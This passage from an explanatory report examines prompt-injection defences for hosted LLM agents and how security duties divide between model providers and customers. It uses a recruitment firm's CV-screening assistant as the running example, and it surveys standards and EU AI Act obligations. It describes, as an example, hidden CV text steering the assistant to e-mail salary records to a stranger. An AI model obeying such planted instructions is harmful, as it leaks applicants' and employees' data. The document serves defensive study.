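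Results from October were worse. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that work through a computer's command line, and tested each adaptation with five models on 200 combinations of task and attack. Neither measurably reduced the attack success rate for any model. With Progent, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and three of the four other models completed 64% to 75% fewer tasks.

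Progent works best with tools that each do one clear thing, so a command line, which can read, delete or send almost anything, is a difficult case. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations. In the same study, Meta-SecAlign, a defence trained into the model, reduced attack success by 55% on a smaller model and 74% on a larger one. But those attacks were static, and Nasr and colleagues had already beaten Meta-SecAlign with adaptive attacks.

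*CapLite* (2026), a design from November for agents built on small models, tries to stop hostile text from choosing the arguments of planned tool calls. Sensitive arguments, such as an e-mail's recipient, must come from the user's own request. Without the component that enforces this rule, agents completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. Under this rule, the recruiter would have to type the panel chair's address in the request.

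*AgentDyn* (2026) mainly tests whether defences remain practical in realistic, open-ended tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it found problems with how Progent and CaMeL assign policies, and with defences that block legitimate work.

### From prototypes to products

Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which developers use to build agents, and to OpenHands, a finished coding agent. The attack success rate fell to around 1% in each case, but the tests used simulated tasks rather than work for customers. Wu and colleagues released IsolateGPT's code and worked with LlamaIndex, another developer-tools supplier, to offer it as a ready-made package, though its availability doesn't show that anyone relies on it.

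Developers can already use the simpler patterns with a rented model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that commercial providers' interfaces let developers force a model's output into a fixed format. The recruitment firm could send each of its forty CVs in a separate request, restrict each reply to a number, and use ordinary code to rank the candidates and send the invitations.

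## Who must put each defence in place, and what do standards require?

Who can install a defence depends on who controls the part of the service it changes. The recruitment firm can send each CV in a separate request on its own, but it can't retrain the model or stop the provider's servers from sharing a cache.

### Shared responsibility

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers' systems separate, while the customer secures its accounts, settings and stored data. The division depends on the service. A firm that rents a bare server has to patch the operating system itself, while a firm that rents an e-mail service mainly has to manage passwords and permissions.

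After a breach, the firm and its storage provider can usually work out who was at fault. If strangers read the firm's CVs, the firm is responsible if an employee made the folder public, and the provider is responsible if a flaw in the storage software let them in. Both sides can recognise a defect because storage software is supposed to behave in a specified way.

A hosted model is harder to fit into this scheme because its behaviour is part of the product, and nobody can specify that behaviour completely. Suppose hidden text in a CV gets the assistant to e-mail salary records to a stranger. The provider trained the model, but the firm gave it file search, an e-mail tool and text from strangers. The provider can say it never promised that every attack would fail, and the firm can say it had no way to make the model more resistant.

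The provider can also change the model's behaviour without any action by the firm. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, for example, a safeguard that customers hadn't chosen made prompt injection more likely to succeed.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires whoever builds a model or system to tell the organisations that deploy it about any threats the builder can't resolve. Those organisations must also tell their users. The deploying organisations still bear the remaining risk, but they know about it.

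### Which defences a customer can add alone

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers can deploy 20 of them without the provider's help. Seven filter or mark text, as guard models and spotlighting do, and four restrict an agent from outside, as CaMeL and Progent do. Five disguise personal details before the text leaves the customer. The other four include a method for training a small model to do a single task, so that it isn't trained to follow instructions in general.

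The remaining 30 defences require action by the provider. They include almost all the training methods, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the separation of one customer's cache from another's, and every cryptographic and hardware protection.

Customers can therefore do a lot about hostile CVs but little about the provider. Twenty of the defences protect against a provider that reads customers' data or misreports what it sells, and customers can deploy only six of those. One is the statistical test for a substituted model, and the others are the five methods of disguising data. For example, the firm could replace applicants' names and addresses. But a work history can also identify someone, and the assistant needs it to score the applicant. Zhou and colleagues note that these methods hide explicit identifiers better than they hide meaning, and that stronger disguise makes the answers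 less useful.

### Confidential computing and encrypted inference

Encryption normally protects a CV on its way to the provider and on the provider's disks. But the server has to decrypt the CV to process it, and an administrator or an intruder who controls the server could then read it.

Confidential computing processes the data in a protected area of the hardware that even the server's operating system can't read. The hardware also issues an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software that is running, which a customer can check before sending anything. Zhou and colleagues cite a benchmark on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which confidential computing slowed most language model queries by less than 7% and had almost no effect on speed with larger models and longer texts. Apple already uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, its service for processing AI requests from its devices.

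Confidential computing has low enough overhead for ordinary use, but the provider has to turn it on and let customers check the attestation. Researchers have long known that attackers can infer protected data from side effects such as timing. Zhou and colleagues found no study of whether a protected system that shares a prompt cache still keeps customers' prompts private from one another. Confidential computing also doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the model inside the protected area still reads the hidden text.

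Encrypted inference goes further and lets the provider compute on data it can't read at any stage. One method divides each number into random-looking shares and gives them to separate parties. Suppose two companies do arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits. The recruitment firm could hide 7 years of experience by sending 52 to one company and 55 to the other, since 52 + 55 = 107, which becomes 7. It could hide another 3 years as 81 and 22. Each company adds its two shares, giving 33 and 77, and the firm adds the results to get 110, which becomes 10. Neither company learns the real numbers unless they pool their shares.

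Addition is easy to do this way, but a language model also has to multiply hidden numbers and apply more complicated functions, which requires the parties to exchange messages. PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with seven billion parameters, took about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 100-token invitation would take more than eight hours. PUMA also assumes that all three of its parties follow the rules. Only two of the eight encrypted inference systems in the review had run on a model of that size. For now, a firm that wants to keep CVs from its provider's staff should ask about confidential computing.

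### Voluntary guidance

The OWASP list is the most practical of the main frameworks for a developer. OWASP (2026) released a new edition on 3 August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new edition kept all ten categories from 2025 but reordered eight. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs, moved up to third because applications now give models more tools. The category for leaked system prompts now covers any context that users aren't meant to see. OWASP also published a separate list for agents in December 2025.

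MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK. Its entries include prompt injection, jailbreaks, the extraction of system prompts and "cost harvesting". Security teams can use it to describe an attack and check which ones they have considered, but it doesn't set out which duties belong to the provider and which to the customer.

Besides its taxonomy of attacks, NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework and the 2024 Generative AI Profile, which cover privacy, information security and components from other companies. Zhou and colleagues class both as general risk management guidance, and note that the profile doesn't list resource abuse as a risk.

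ETSI's standard is more useful for dividing the work, because most of its requirements specify who must meet them. ETSI (2025) published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles. In December it became a European standard, EN 304 223, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Its main roles are "developers", who create or adapt a model or system, and "system operators", who deploy one. The model provider is a developer, and the recruitment firm is both a developer and a system operator because it built the assistant and runs it.

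ETSI requires anyone who offers a model interface to outsiders to protect it from attack, for example by limiting the rate of requests. Developers and operators must give a system only the permissions it needs on other systems, repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use, and maintain a tested plan for incidents. Operators must log what the system and its users do. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again, and that they help operators prepare for changes, for instance by offering numbered versions of the interface. It also recommends that both developers and operators make sure their cloud contracts support these requirements.

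A firm does not have to follow the standard unless a contract or a law refers to it. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no underlying directive or regulation.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties start at different times. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law postponed many of them in July 2026, days before they were due to apply.

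| Duty | Who has it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take measures to improve staff's understanding of AI | Companies that supply or use AI systems | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk" | Model providers | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Most transparency duties, including marking generated content | Companies that supply or use the systems concerned | In force since August 2026; older systems had until 2 December to mark content |
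| Security and other requirements for high-risk systems used in employment | Mainly whoever supplies the system | From 2 December 2027 |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing and ensure cybersecurity protection. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal questions on 24 August, including some about Article 55. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. By late November, the Commission had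 questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The recruitment assistant would count as high-risk, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example. Under the Act, the recruitment firm would probably be the assistant's "provider", because it built the assistant and put it into service. The firm would keep the duties for the assistant even though another company trained the model it rents.

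Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require the assistant to resist outsiders who try to alter its outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Article 15* mentions poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, although hidden instructions in a CV seem to be covered. It also requires only an "appropriate" level of security and doesn't specify how many attacks may succeed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

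The Act does address the division of work. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, keeps the requirement that the supplier of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the system's supplier needs to comply. This duty is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so it too applies from December 2027. A legal right to this help could matter a good deal to a small firm, which has little power to negotiate with a large provider. The firm could already ask for this help in its next contract.

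### What the frameworks leave out

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations, including the 2025 OWASP list, ATLAS, NIST's guidance and the AI Act. None requires that customers be able to verify which model answered a request or how many tokens the provider billed. Several cover supply-chain attacks that use malicious files, but not a working service that runs a different model without customers' knowledge. OWASP's 2026 edition has the same ten categories, so it probably has the same gap.

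ETSI's standard, which Zhou and colleagues didn't review, comes closer. It requires developers to publish digital fingerprints of any model components they give to others, so recipients can check that the components are genuine. But a customer of a hosted model receives no components to check, and the standard doesn't mention billing. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model presumably breaks its contract already, but the customer would have difficulty finding out.

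Customers can run the statistical test for a substituted model themselves, but it needs a public copy of the model for comparison and can't check the bill. Other technical remedies need the provider's cooperation. A system called zkLLM can prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's parameters. It works for models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. Another system, CoIn, checks counts of hidden reasoning tokens. It detected up to 94.7% of false counts in tests, but can't confirm that the tokens came from the right model.

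OWASP and ATLAS both list cost attacks, but none of the 50 defences targets them. The firm can still set a spending limit, as with any cloud service. But once an attacker has used up the budget, the limit will shut out the recruiters too, so an alert set well below it is also worth having.

### Responsibilities for the recruitment assistant

The table applies ETSI's requirements and the division that Zhou and colleagues found to the recruitment assistant. Where neither determines who is responsible for a defence, the table assigns it to whoever controls the relevant part of the service. "Developer" here means the recruitment firm.

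| Risk or task | Responsible | Provider's part | Developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a CV | Both | Train the model to resist them and publish test results | Limit what the model can do after reading a CV |
| Excessive permissions | Developer | Document how the tools behave | Remove unneeded tools and check recipients in code |
| Jailbreaks and misuse by users | Both | Train refusals, run classifiers and investigate suspicious accounts | Control who can log in and act on warnings |
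| Key management | Both | Offer keys with limited powers and cancel stolen ones quickly | Keep keys out of published code and replace them regularly |
| Leaks to other customers | Provider | Separate customers' caches and hide packet sizes | Use separate cache labels if several employers share the assistant |
| Provider's access to CVs | Both | Offer confidential computing that customers can check | Send only the details that scoring needs |
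| Inflated bills | Both | Offer spending limits and detailed usage records | Limit output length and set alerts |
| Wrong model or token count | Provider | Give customers evidence of what ran | Avoid unknown resellers and watch for changes in the answers |
| Model updates and fine-tuning | Both | Announce changes and keep older versions available for a time | Repeat security tests before switching |
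| Logging | Both | Record requests and account activity | Record inputs, outputs and tool calls, and protect them like the CVs |
| Incident response | Both | Warn affected customers and fix the model or service | Disable tools, replace keys and inform the applicants affected |
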